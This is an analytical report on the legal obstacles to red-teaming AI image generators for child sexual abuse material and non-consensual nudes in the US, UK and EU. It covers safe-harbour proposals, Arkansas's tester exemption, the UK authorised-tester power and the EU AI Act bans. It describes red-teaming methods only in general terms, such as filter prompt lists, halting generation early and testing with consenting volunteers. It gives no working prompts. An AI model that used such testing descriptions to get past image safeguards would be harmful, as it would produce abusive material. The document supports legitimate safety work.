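A company that runs its own test can't simply destroy what it finds, although the statute implies that it has that choice. The Technology Coalition states that companies must report illegal content from red-teaming to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the nonprofit clearinghouse for such reports, or to another relevant authority. The REPORT Act of 2024 also requires companies to preserve what they report for a year.

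The Technology Coalition has written a standard template for these reports. A company can use it to tell NCMEC and the police that the picture came from a test and that there is no suspect or victim of the usual kind, so that they do not waste time looking for one. The template is sensible, but it gives the company no immunity. The company is still sending the authorities a written account of how its staff made an illegal picture, and it is trusting them to see this as safety work.

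The same problem discourages companies from publishing their results. The Technology Coalition wants companies to disclose enough about their methods for readers to interpret the numbers, since 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts is very different from 500 in 10 million, but a company that did this for illegal images would reveal how many it had made.

### Who may run the test?

Kale and colleagues summarise what American law lets different groups do with CSAM.

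| Group | Hold it | Train a model on it | Generate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No |
| AI developers and providers | Only in limited cases | Only in limited cases | No |
| Reporting hotlines, such as NCMEC | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the police are allowed to run the direct test, and Kale and colleagues warn that the police may lack the money or technical skill to do it. NCMEC knows more than almost anyone about the real material, but it is not allowed to prompt a model to see whether it can imitate that material.

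These bodies can give developers some help, such as a hotline granting a company limited, secure access to real material for building a detector. But the arrangement is slow. David Rust-Smith, the Thorn engineer, told Mithani that when one of Thorn's models performs badly, his team has to wait for feedback from partners who can legally store and view the images. An AI company that wanted to test every new version of a model before release would find that delay hard to accept.

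### Testing without making the picture

According to Kale and colleagues, most developers that disclose anything about their methods say they either test lawful stand-ins or avoid the subject. In a small experiment showing what a stand-in can reveal, Kale and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of people with blonde hair and photographs of people wearing glasses, but none showing both. The models could still generate images of blonde people in glasses, as long as the training data had enough examples of each.

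This supports the common assumption that a model able to draw children and nude adults can combine them, and it gives developers reason to doubt that a model is safe just because it wasn't trained on CSAM. But the experiment measured only what a model can draw, and a finished product also has filters and refusal training. Testing the two abilities separately doesn't show whether the product would block nearly every request to combine them or could be bypassed with a simple trick.

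An evaluator can test a filter by giving it a list of dangerous prompts with no image generator attached. Her legal position is much better because the test can't produce a picture. The quality of the test depends on the list, though, and Kale and colleagues caution that testers' prompts may not resemble what offenders type. There is also no public benchmark for comparing different companies' filters.

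Kale and colleagues suggest stopping the generator early. Many image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture emerges, so an auditor might be able to tell from a half-finished image what the generator would produce, and stop it there. If this works, staff are spared from having to look at the result. The legal risk may remain, since a prosecutor could call an interrupted run an attempted crime.

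Evaluators could also examine the model's internal workings for signs that it can combine the two ideas. Kale and colleagues found no research that uses this approach to check for CSAM. Researchers would have to validate it on a model known to produce the material, and looking for such a model carries its own legal risks. Even checking whether a model has memorised illegal training images currently requires prompting it for them.

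### Pfefferkorn's case for a federal safe harbour

Pfefferkorn told Mithani that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders try whatever they like. She thinks the law should encourage the big companies to make their models as safe as they can, because tens of millions of people use those models every day.

Her evidence comes mainly from the 52 interviews used in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, which she co-wrote. The interviewees included platform staff, police officers and legislators, and the report finds that legal risk is hindering red-teaming at mainstream AI companies. Companies have an obvious interest in blaming the law for tests they have not run. But Thorn's engineer gives the same explanation, even though Thorn sells red-teaming sessions to AI companies and would profit from doing more.

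She also cites hacking law, where the Justice Department protected good-faith security researchers only after major hacks by Russian adversaries, according to *Child Pornography Laws Have a Major Flaw* (2026), Newser's summary of her op-ed. She wants Congress to hold hearings on Grok immediately rather than wait years again.

She recommends a narrow federal statute, written as a concise bill like the REPORT Act, which passed the Senate by unanimous consent. She also considered an executive order and private agreements between single companies and the Justice Department. An executive order would be quicker, but a president can revoke one at any time, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office. She thinks private agreements would not work for a whole industry.

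### What could go wrong with a safe harbour?

The obvious danger is that offenders will pose as testers. Pfefferkorn would therefore protect only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. A court could easily check this, and the rule would have stopped someone in Larry Matthews's position from claiming the protection. It would also exclude an academic who tests a model without the maker's agreement. Kale and colleagues would instead let vetted institutions carry out limited, secure evaluations. These institutions could include a university that the company would rather keep out. But someone would have to vet the institutions, and a small developer might wait a long time for an approved tester.

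Pixel Envy agrees with Pfefferkorn about the law but doubts that xAI is much interested in a safer model. A safe harbour would permit testing without requiring it, so a company that prefers not to know whether its model produces banned material could still decline to test, but it could no longer use legal risk as an excuse. The same post complains that the industry often outsources red-teaming to contractors in developing countries. Pfefferkorn's contract rule might cover those workers under American law, but Congress can't protect them from prosecution in their own countries.

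Testing can also hurt the people who do it. Kale and colleagues list trauma and post-traumatic stress among the risks of exposure to CSAM, and a safe harbour would probably lead more people to look at more of it. Congress could reduce this exposure by requiring automated scoring where possible.

The tests might also miss the models that offenders use. Kale and colleagues write that most AI-generated abuse material now comes from open-source models, which people download and retrain at home. Better tests of a company's online service won't change those models. But a developer can test an open model before publishing it, while it can still fix or withhold it. A safe harbour limited to online services would not cover those tests.

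Pfefferkorn has met a more political objection in Congress, that making red-teaming safer helps "Big Tech" when it ought to be punished. But Congress can give companies a safe harbour for testing their models and still hold them liable for what customers do with the product.

### What officials and OpenAI have proposed

The federal government has acknowledged the legal barriers to red-teaming for CSAM but has not resolved them. A report commissioned under one of Biden's executive orders noted the barriers and called for more research into how to do this testing.

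OpenAI's blueprint *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) asks states for a safe harbour and federal policymakers for "clear protections for good-faith image-based red teaming", to be developed with the Justice Department. In a foreword, the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah welcomed the blueprint and praised its layered safeguards. They did not mention the safe harbour, so their support is little evidence of whether state prosecutors would accept one. They also lead an AI task force that OpenAI co-chairs for industry.

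Another part of the blueprint could increase evaluators' legal risk. OpenAI wants states to punish deliberate attempts to create CSAM with a prompt, even when the model refuses. It says this would support action against offenders who "repeatedly test safeguards", which red-teamers also do. If a state adopted the attempt offence without the safe harbour, an evaluator could commit a crime by testing a model that refused every prompt.

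The best-known federal bills address other matters. The STOP CSAM Act passed committee unanimously and was waiting for a Senate floor vote, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Its 2025 version would require platforms to state in their reports to NCMEC whether an image is AI-generated, if they can reasonably tell. A platform that knowingly left this out could face a penalty of $50,000 to $250,000. Pfefferkorn objects that platforms will inevitably make some mistakes because it is hard to be certain about highly realistic images. A red team would know because it generated the image itself, so the bill would require testers to report their own conduct accurately. Pfefferkorn mentions no protection for testers in her detailed criticism of the bill.

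The Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act in January 2026 in response to the Grok scandal, and the bill then went to the House. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes it as strengthening protection and accountability for AI-enabled sexual exploitation. A House bill that would add another ban, on child pornography produced with AI, had not moved beyond its introduction by 16 June 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

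The PROACTIV AI Data Act comes closer to safety work. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish voluntary advice on removing known CSAM from training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training*. The advice would help developers clean a dataset, but an evaluator would still have no lawful way to check whether the cleaning had worked.

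### How Arkansas wrote an exception for testers

Arkansas has enacted an express exemption for "adversarial testing", which Congress has not done. The exemption is part of House Bill 1877, which the governor signed on 22 April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill to expand criminal offences related to child sexual abuse*. The law also extends the state's offences related to child sexual abuse to AI-generated images that an ordinary person would take for pictures of a real child.

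The Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1877* (2025) makes an exception for red-teaming or a similar exercise that takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with an AI developer. The tester must act in good faith to prevent, detect or reduce the risk that AI systems will generate CSAM. The exception does not protect anyone who tests for "personal or exploitative purposes", or for reasons unrelated to legitimate AI safety testing. It does not limit the number of pictures, which makes it far more useful for measuring a failure rate than the defence in section 2252A.

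However, the exception has three weaknesses. The first is that it may not cover every tester. It protects an "interactive computer service", a term from federal internet law for businesses that let many users reach a server. A company with an online chatbot probably qualifies. It is less clear that the term covers an outside evaluator or a developer that only publishes model weights. The evaluator could argue that the law expressly excludes a *person* who tests for exploitative purposes, which would be unnecessary if the exception never protected individuals. That argument is reasonable, but a legislature that wanted to protect outside evaluators could have named them.

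The exception's second weakness is that it covers only two of the offences the law changed. A third, electronic facilitation of child sexual abuse, forbids sending certain statements by computer to solicit sexual conduct with a child or a depiction of it, and now includes computer-generated depictions. A prosecutor might argue that a red-team prompt is a statement soliciting such a depiction. The legislature probably had in mind people who approach children or trade images with each other, but *expressio unius* would favour the prosecutor because the law exempts testers from the other two offences and not from this one. Legislators who add a testing exception should apply it to every offence a tester might commit.

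The third weakness, which Arkansas can't fix, is that state exceptions of this kind give no protection from federal law, as Mithani notes. Ohio's exception didn't protect Boland from it either.

The exception also does not bind other states. The campaign group Enough Abuse, in a count cited by OpenAI, found that 45 states had laws on AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM by August 2025. If an evaluator in Little Rock runs her test on a cloud company's servers in another state, prosecutors in that state may apply its law to the files.

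## Why did the United Kingdom write a testing defence into its law on AI-generated child abuse images?

Arkansas wrote its exception for testers directly into two offences. The United Kingdom has instead given ministers the power to create a defence and to choose who may use it. English law already gave some researchers a defence for possessing CSAM, but the defences for making it were much narrower.

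### A genuine researcher, still guilty

A person charged with possessing an indecent image of a child under the Criminal Justice Act 1988 can plead that she had a "legitimate reason". The Protection of Children Act 1978 gives the same defence to people who distribute or show such images, or who hold them in order to do so, but not to people who make them.

The High Court considered both offences in *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions; Goodland v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000). It quashed one conviction for possession because the defendant did not know that his browser had stored the images in a hidden cache. It also held that "making" includes deliberate copying but not accidental copying. These rulings may help an evaluator whose computer keeps copies she doesn't know about, but not one who prompts a model for an image. Lord Justice Simon Brown described making as "an offence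 to which no defence whatever is available".

The court also considered academic research as a reason for possession and treated it purely as a question of fact, according to a summary by LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors. A researcher can therefore succeed only by persuading the court in her own case, and her success doesn't guarantee the next researcher's. A 2019 Court of Appeal judgment, published by The National Archives, concerned a woman with an illegal video on her phone. The jury had to decide whether her reason for having it was genuine and, if so, whether it was legitimate, and she had to show that both were more likely than not.

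Without such a defence, a research purpose can reduce someone's sentence but not prevent a conviction, as happened to Christopher Bagley, a professor who said he was researching child sex abuse. Times Higher Education reported that police found 94 images on floppy disks at his home and office, and that he admitted 16 charges of making indecent photographs. After a two-day hearing about his reasons, the judge accepted that the research might well be genuine and gave him a three-year conditional discharge.

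Parliament has since added the defence for images made to prevent or investigate crime, as section 1B of the 1978 Act, *Exception for criminal proceedings, investigations etc*. The defence requires that making the image was "necessary", so a prosecutor would ask an evaluator why lawful substitutes were not good enough. Section 1B also covers people who make images while assisting the regulator OFCOM with its online safety functions, and they don't have to prove necessity, so an evaluator is in a much stronger position if OFCOM has asked her to run the test.

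The Director of Public Prosecutions must also consent before anyone brings a case under the 1978 Act. This makes a rash prosecution less likely, but an evaluator can't know in advance how the Director will decide.

### What ministers told Parliament

On 12 November 2025 the government proposed a new testing power as an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. Its press release said that developers couldn't carry out safety testing. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), which explains the amendment to Parliament, said only that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk". Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, told the House of Lords later that month that testers faced "significant legal jeopardy" and could be prosecuted if they created illegal images (Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*).

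The more careful statements are probably right, since section 1B might have protected some testers. None of the statements cited a prosecution of a tester. But a company deciding whether to let its staff generate illegal images has good reason to worry about a defence that the staff would have to prove in court.

The government also pointed to growing abuse. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* shows that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, acted on 426 reports of AI-generated material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. The number of individual images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, though more of them were in the most severe category.

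The bill already included a narrower power to authorise tests, in the same clause that banned AI image-generators. The November amendment replaced that power. According to Hanson (2025), *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, the new version also covers extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images, and advice on how to groom children. Including grooming advice matters for chatbots, which can give it without producing an image.

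### The ban on image-generators

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will add the offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 as section 46A. The government's factsheet on the Act says that offenders retrain ordinary AI models on abuse imagery, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The law already banned the images but not the retrained models.

The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" because it targets offenders who optimise models to produce child abuse images. Section 46A doesn't contain that limit, so it may cover an evaluator who retrains a model to produce these images.

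Two of the defences won't help her. One covers people who received a generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The other covers people who had no reason to suspect what they possessed or supplied. Neither applies to someone charged with making or adapting a generator.

Her managers could be liable too, because a director or manager who consents to or connives in a company's offence is also guilty of it. A signed test plan might help to prove the company's protective purpose, but it would also prove who consented. The offence covers acts abroad by British companies, so moving the test to a foreign server wouldn't necessarily avoid liability.

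The defences for crime prevention, the intelligence services and people who assist OFCOM are in section 46B, and the defendant has to prove them.

### Who may become an authorised tester?

The technology testing defence is in a separate part of the Act. Section 111 allows the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, to make regulations that give authorised people a defence to certain offences. Three things have to happen before an evaluator can use it:

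1. The minister makes the regulations, after consulting the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities where the rules touch on matters they control.
2. Both Houses of Parliament approve the regulations.
3. The minister authorises the evaluator or her organisation. Parliament doesn't vote on individual authorisations.

The Act does not define who qualifies for authorisation. The government has named AI developers and the IWF as possible testers, and according to the memorandum, officials in government departments could also be authorised. A university could apply if the regulations allow it, but section 111 sets no criteria for choosing between applicants and contains no mention of a right of appeal. An academic who wants to check a company's claims could therefore do so only if the minister were willing to allow it.

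The defence can cover activities "in the course of, or in connection with" two kinds of testing. The first is investigating whether someone has made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, for example after finding a suspicious model online. The second is checking whether a technology can be used to create such material, for example by red-teaming an ordinary image model before release. Saving a picture and reporting the failure would probably count as connected with the test. Using the pictures to train a better filter is more doubtful, because that is closer to repairing the model than testing it.

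The defence can apply to any of the offences listed in section 112. The list is long because one test can involve several offences. It includes making, possessing and distributing indecent images of children, and possessing an image-generator. It also includes sending indecent messages over a public network, which an evaluator could do by typing a prompt or sending her results.

The list includes the offence of possessing a "paedophile manual". Another section of the Act, not yet in force, will extend that offence to advice on creating child abuse images. An evaluator's report on which prompts got past a model's safeguards might count as such advice, so she could need a defence for it even after deleting every image.

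The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation, change or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover the cost of running the scheme. The regulations can make it an offence to break the conditions, punishable only with a fine. The government planned to bring together experts to design safeguards against leaks and protections for researchers' wellbeing, but the Act leaves the details to the regulations and the minister.

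The penalty for breaching a condition will matter a great deal to testers. The regulations could withdraw the defence for any breach, so a tester could be prosecuted for the original offence over a late form or a badly labelled file. They could instead impose fines for small breaches and withdraw the defence only for serious ones. The UK government wrote of a tester "failing substantially to comply", which suggests that it was mainly worried about serious breaches.

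Parliament could more simply have extended the "legitimate reason" defence to making the images. That would have helped someone in Bagley's position without requiring a minister's approval. But courts would have judged each test only afterwards, so companies would still have had no assurance in advance. The government also wanted control over how testers store the material. The resulting law is much better for a large company that can get an authorisation than for a small research group that can't.

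### Could the crime-prevention defence already cover a red-teamer?

An evaluator without an authorisation could still rely on the crime-prevention defence in section 46B, because the developer will use her results to stop offenders from misusing the model.

The wording of the crime-prevention defence favours her. Anyone can use it, whereas the defences for intelligence officers and OFCOM depend on who the person is or whom she helps. It also requires only that she acted *for the purposes of* preventing crime, while section 1B of the 1978 Act requires that making the image was *necessary*. Parliament could have repeated the older wording but did not. The government's memorandum describes testing in terms similar to the new defence, referring to organisations that test technologies "with a view to preventing future crimes".

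The strongest argument against an evaluator who relies on section 46B is the testing power. Section 112 lists the image-generator offence among those that need a testing defence, which would seem unnecessary if every honest tester already had one. A prosecutor could add that Parliament wanted ministers to vet testers and set conditions, and that she is avoiding both. This is a form of *expressio unius*. The May 2026 factsheet gives the prosecutor some support, because it mentions the defences for OFCOM and the intelligence agencies and then presents the testing defence as the route for other organisations.

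But overlapping defences are not unusual. An intelligence officer who studies an image-generator to catch an offender could use two of the defences in section 46B, and nobody would conclude that one of them excludes her. The testing power is also useful even if section 46B protects most red-teamers, because the power covers many other offences and lets a tester get permission beforehand. Section 111 does not state that it is the only lawful way to test.

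The evaluator therefore seems to have the better argument, at least if she reports her results to someone who can fix the model. Her case is weaker if she only wants to publish a comparison of models, because that is less directly linked to preventing crime. No court has decided the point, because section 46A is not yet in force.

Winning on that point would protect her only under section 46B, which applies to the generator. The pictures still fall under the 1978 Act, which has a stricter test of necessity, so she might lawfully retrain the model and then commit an offence by using it. The testing power could also make necessity harder to prove. Once the authorisation scheme is running, a prosecutor can say that she had the lawful alternative of applying for authorisation.

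### A different test for apps that undress people

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a similar offence for generators of "purported intimate images", such as apps that make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked. It differs from the child abuse offence in several ways that matter to evaluators.

| | Child abuse image-generators (section 46A) | Intimate image generators (section 66I) |
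|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | Make, adapt, possess, supply, offer to supply | Make, adapt, supply, offer to supply |
| How to tell what the thing is "for" | No test given | What a reasonable person would think in all the circumstances |
| Defence of taking all reasonable steps | No | Yes |
| Defences for crime prevention, intelligence services and OFCOM | Yes | Yes |
| On the list for the testing defence | Yes | No |
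| Maximum sentence | Five years | Three years |

The reasonable-person test could help a careful evaluator. A retrained copy of a model on a locked computer, with a test plan and a deletion date, would look different to a reasonable person from the same copy advertised on a website. But under the same test, a court could convict a developer who honestly thought his app was harmless, if a reasonable person would have seen what it was for.

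A person also has a defence if she took all reasonable steps to stop anyone from using the generator to create such images without the consent of the person shown. An evaluator who kept the altered copy secure and used only photographs of consenting adults would have a strong claim to this defence. It also gives developers a reason to test, because a company that never checked whether its safeguards worked would struggle to show that it had taken all reasonable steps.

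Yet section 112 leaves this offence out, which is odd. The testing defence can cover an authorised tester who creates an intimate image, asks someone to create one or shares one, but not one who adapts a model to produce such images. Parliament may have thought the other defences were enough, or forgotten to update the list. The Home Office had foreseen that kind of mistake, and ministers can add the offence by regulations. Until they do, even an authorised tester who adapts a model would have to rely on the defences in the offence itself.

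### What is in force?

The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's note on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The offence on intimate image generators took effect then, so an evaluator who adapts a model to undress adults already needs one of that offence's defences. The official text of 25 August still marked the ban on child abuse image-generators as prospective, meaning not yet in force.

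The power to create the testing defence also took effect on 29 June, but it protects nobody until ministers have made regulations and authorised testers. Neither the Act nor the government's May factsheet names an authorised tester. An evaluator should ask to see both the regulations and her authorisation before she starts. Without them, she faces the problem with the 1978 Act that ministers described in November 2025, and her best protection may be a request from OFCOM.

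## Does the European Union's ban on AI-generated intimate and child abuse images allow red-teaming?

British ministers can choose who may run a dangerous test, but the European Union mostly leaves that decision to national law. It has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or non-consensual intimate material, and a CSAM tester is exempt only if her country's law gives her a defence. The EU mentions red-teaming only in the law's preamble, and only for CSAM. An evaluator who tests whether a system will generate fake nudes of adults has no exception, though she is less likely to need one.

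### What the two bans cover

The bans come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. They have applied since 2 December 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new wording of Article 5, which lists prohibited AI practices.

Point (ba) covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, "except where a 'without right' defence applies under national law". Both points forbid placing such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it.

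Paragraph 1a limits both bans. A company breaks them by releasing a system only if the system's intended purpose is to generate the material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks adequate safeguards. A *deployer*, roughly someone who uses an AI system professionally, breaks them only by using a system "for the purpose of generating or manipulating" the material.

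An evaluator who writes the prompts is probably a deployer, while an engineer who only reads her report probably isn't. Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act* (2026), a summary of draft guidelines on the Act's transparency duties, suggests that people who receive AI-generated content but have no authority over the system's use are unlikely to be deployers. The guidelines also exclude purely personal use from deployers' duties. If that exclusion also holds for the new bans, they could apply to a paid evaluator but not to an offender at home, who could then be punished only under criminal law.

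### A defence that national law has to supply

"Without right" is a term from Directive 2011/93, the EU's criminal-law directive on child sexual abuse. Radel-Cormann (2026), in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, explains that the term allows but does not oblige member states to provide a defence for conduct relating to material that has, for example, a medical or scientific purpose.

According to Recital 13 in the regulation's preamble, the exception includes, for example, authorities generating CSAM to investigate crime. It also includes the legitimate use of a system in "red-teaming and evaluation activities" that assess whether the system complies with the ban.

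The sentence begins with "activities carried out under domestic legal powers", so it is unclear whether red-teaming is one of those activities or a separate item. If it is one of them, an evaluator needs a specific power in national law, as a police officer does. Otherwise, an ordinary defence for scientific work could be enough. The second reading seems more natural because private testers rarely have any legal powers, but a cautious company would want a national authority to confirm it.

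The recital also covers only tests of compliance with this ban, which may leave out some useful ones. Under paragraph 1a, a company must guard against misuse that does not require "significant technical modification" of its system. Testing whether a clever prompt gets past the safeguards therefore fits the recital well. Retraining a copy to see how easily an offender could remove its refusals fits less well, because retraining may count as a significant modification, which the company doesn't have to guard against.

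### How much can a recital do?

Recitals explain why legislators adopted a law and help readers understand its articles. During the negotiations, Estonia complained that one draft recital was hard to follow, even though recitals are meant to make provisions clearer, according to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). EU courts use recitals to choose between possible meanings of an article, but a recital has no binding force of its own and can't create an exception that the articles leave out.

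Recital 13's support for red-teaming therefore can't give an evaluator a defence. Point (bb) requires a defence that applies "under national law", so an evaluator whose country has none does not meet the condition.

Recital 13 can help an evaluator if her national law is vague. Suppose her country excuses anyone who handles CSAM for a "legitimate purpose" and no court has decided whether that includes testing an AI model. National courts generally try to read their own law consistently with EU law, and the recital is good evidence that the EU considers some red-teaming legitimate. It might also make a prosecutor hesitate. Evaluators subject to American CSAM law have no comparable statement from Congress.

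### One test in two countries

One hypothetical member state excuses people who make or possess CSAM for genuine scientific work, while another excuses only the police. An AI company hires an outside evaluator to test whether its image generator, already on sale across the EU, will produce CSAM.

In the first country she has a defence to the criminal charge, and the same defence takes her use of the system outside the AI Act's ban. In the second she has neither. She could still argue that her purpose was to measure the safeguards and not to generate pictures, but that argument concerns the AI Act and would not answer the criminal charge. The European Union makes clear in recital 15 that the bans do not prevent prosecution under other laws. (If both sets of penalties are criminal in nature, member states must respect the rule against punishing someone twice for the same conduct.)

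A company with offices in both countries would presumably run the test in the country that allows it. The other country would then benefit from a safer model while forbidding the test that made it safer. A small developer based only in the country that forbids the test could not easily do the same, and moving the work abroad might not protect the developer if some of the files stayed on a server at home.

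A real member state's defence may be narrower than the first country's. If it covers possessing the images but not making them, like the "legitimate reason" defence in English law, it protects a researcher who studies pictures a model has already produced, but not one who prompts the model for more. A member state could avoid this problem by adding a defence for making images in tests, or by designating testers in advance, as the United Kingdom plans to do.

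Point (bb) takes its definition of the banned material from Directive 2011/93, and recital 13 refers to the same directive for the defence. Revising the directive could therefore change what testers may do without any amendment to the AI Act.

### The same test with a photograph of an adult

Suppose the company asks the evaluator to test the same image generator for fake nudes of adults. She wants to know whether a user can upload a photograph of a woman and get back a picture of her undressed.

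She can do most of this lawfully without an exception, because point (ba) applies only where the person depicted has not consented. She can recruit adult volunteers who agree to the test, upload their photographs and write in the prompts that they show strangers or a former girlfriend. The system receives no information about the volunteers' consent, so the test of its safeguards is realistic.

Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and must be for "that generation or manipulation", so a general release form for a photo shoot would not be enough. The evaluator should describe the kinds of pictures the system may produce and who will see them. She should also be wary of asking her own junior staff, who may find it hard to refuse.

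Recital 12 describes two other kinds of picture outside this ban. The first is pictures that don't depict an identifiable person, so a red-teamer can test with invented adults. The second is realistic pictures that are only partly nude and reveal no intimate parts. Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* mentions fake pictures of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie as a recent example of the problem, but those might well fall outside the ban because they are only partly nude.

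None of this works for CSAM. A child can't consent to it, and recital 11 refers to "wholly or partially synthetic material", so a picture of an invented child can be illegal too.

| | Intimate material, point (ba) | CSAM, point (bb) |
|---|---|---|
| Can the depicted person's consent make the test lawful? | Yes | No |
| Can the evaluator use an invented person? | Yes | Not safely |
| Does the ban on use depend on the user's purpose? | Yes | Yes |
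| Is there a "without right" exception? | No | Yes, if national law has the defence |
| Does the preamble mention red-teaming? | No | Yes |

Testing with volunteers can't cover every case, though. Some safeguards recognise famous names or faces, and the people most at risk from fake nudes include politicians and actresses who are unlikely to volunteer. An evaluator may have to enter a particular prime minister's name to test whether the system protects that person. If the safeguard fails, the evaluator has generated the forbidden material without the prime minister's consent.

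### Does the silence in point (ba) forbid that test?

The first argument against her is *expressio unius*. The EU adopted the two bans together, in neighbouring points of one article, and gave only the ban on CSAM an exception that can cover red-teaming. It also considered when consent should be unnecessary. Recital 12 allows doctors to use AI-generated depictions of a patient's intimate parts for diagnosis or treatment if the patient can't consent, for instance in an emergency. Since the next recital mentions red-teamers, legislators could easily have mentioned them here too.

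The evaluator would reply that she doesn't need an exception, because the ban on use covers only people whose purpose is to generate the material. Her purpose is to test whether the safeguards work, and she would be pleased if the system refused. Recital 12 says the ban does not cover using a system for lawful purposes or generating the material by accident. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority also said the rules concern the systems' intended purpose and use, not the technology itself, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026).

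She could add that the ban makes little sense without testing. A company whose system could foreseeably produce fake nudes must have safeguards that "reliably prevent" them, and under recital 12 those safeguards should work "demonstrably". The company can hardly demonstrate this if nobody may try to defeat them. The drafters may also have meant nothing by leaving the exception out of point (ba). Point (bb) refers to a criminal-law directive that already used the term "without right", so they may simply have copied the term from there.

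Her argument about purpose has a serious weakness, because paragraph 1a applies the same purpose limit to CSAM. If red-teamers never have the purpose of generating the material, the drafters had no need to mention their *use* of a system in recital 13. The drafters seem to have thought that red-teaming could break the ban unless an exception applied. Under recital 12, a deployer who gets around the safeguards for the forbidden purpose also breaks the ban. Red-teamers get around safeguards too, and although they hope to make the system safer, they are still trying to make it produce the material.

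Legislators sometimes repeat themselves to reassure people, so this weakness doesn't defeat the argument. The EU's Court of Justice also considers a law's aims and context as well as its words, so the evaluator has a better chance there than before a strict textualist. But this law also aims to protect the person in the picture. Recital 11 describes non-consensual intimate material as "sexual violence and abuse against individuals", and a court that took this seriously might reason as Judge Sutton did about the two girls in Boland's exhibits.

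The result probably depends on how she designs the test. If she uses the system to undress hundreds of strangers in photographs collected from the internet, she will struggle to explain why she did not use volunteers. If she enters a few famous names that the company says its system blocks, has software delete any picture before a person sees it, and stops the first time the block fails, she can reasonably argue that her purpose was to check the block. No court has ruled on either kind of test.

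### A ban written in a few months

The history of the bans offers some support to both sides. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission's original proposal, part of a package to simplify EU digital law, would have left the list of prohibited practices unchanged. The Grok scandal changed that, and by 20 January 2026 the EU's tech chief was talking about adding a ban to the AI Act, according to Brandstätter and Bertuzzi's *EU mulling ban on AI-generated non-consensual sexual images, tech chief says* (2026).

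Spain proposed a ban in the Council, where national governments negotiate. In comments sent in by late February, Belgium supported the aim but did not want the ban to delay the rest of the package. Finland opposed adding any new prohibited practices for the same reason. Slovenia and Ireland were in favour, but Slovenia warned against duplicating existing EU law, and Ireland asked for careful drafting "to avoid any unintended consequences".

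Negotiators agreed the final text on 7 May, and the European Parliament approved it on 16 June, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position by the digital-rights network EDRi and other civil society groups, argues that legislators rushed the bans and used the wrong process, because Article 112 of the AI Act already provided a way to review the prohibited practices.

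An evaluator could argue that point (ba) lacks an exception only because the negotiators were rushed and overlooked it. During the parliamentary debate Michael McNamara, one of the two members leading the Parliament's work on the package, described the targets as systems "designed to strip clothes from photographs of real people" in order to humiliate them. He was evidently not worried about testers. But recital 13 mentions testers, so somebody thought of them before the text was final. A court may doubt that the negotiators remembered red-teaming for one ban and forgot it for the other.

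### Testing before release

The AI Act also has two general exemptions that don't depend on the kind of image. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market. This fits the new bans well, since a company testing an unreleased model has not placed it on the market or put it into service. Recital 12 adds that the ban should not stop companies from developing a system's technical ability to generate images.

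Under the AI Act, a company therefore faces much less risk when it tests whether its next version will generate fake nudes than an outsider does when she tests the version already on sale. The exemption is less useful for a trial with members of the public, because the Act treats testing in real-world conditions separately. It also does not help an academic whose reason for checking a product is that people are using it.

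Article 2(6) exempts systems that exist only for scientific research. A commercial image generator doesn't qualify just because a scientist uses it. A copy that she retrains in her laboratory might qualify, and she could need the exemption because the copy's intended purpose may be to produce the forbidden pictures. The Commission reads the exemption narrowly in its draft guidelines on transparency. According to Mondaq's summary, the transparency duties still apply if a research system's outputs are also used outside research. If the Commission took the same view of the bans, she could lose the exemption by giving the pictures to a company to train a commercial filter.

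Both exemptions are from the AI Act only. If an unreleased model generates an illegal image of a child, national criminal law applies just as it would to a released model. An evaluator testing for CSAM therefore needs a defence under national law at every stage. For intimate images of adults, the stage of the test can determine whether the Act's ban applies.

### Guidelines, complaints and fines

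On the day the bans took effect, the European Commission published draft guidelines on how they apply and invited comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Evaluators could use the consultation to ask for a worked example of a test that uses a famous person's name, or to ask the Commission to clarify whether recital 13 requires a specific power in national law.

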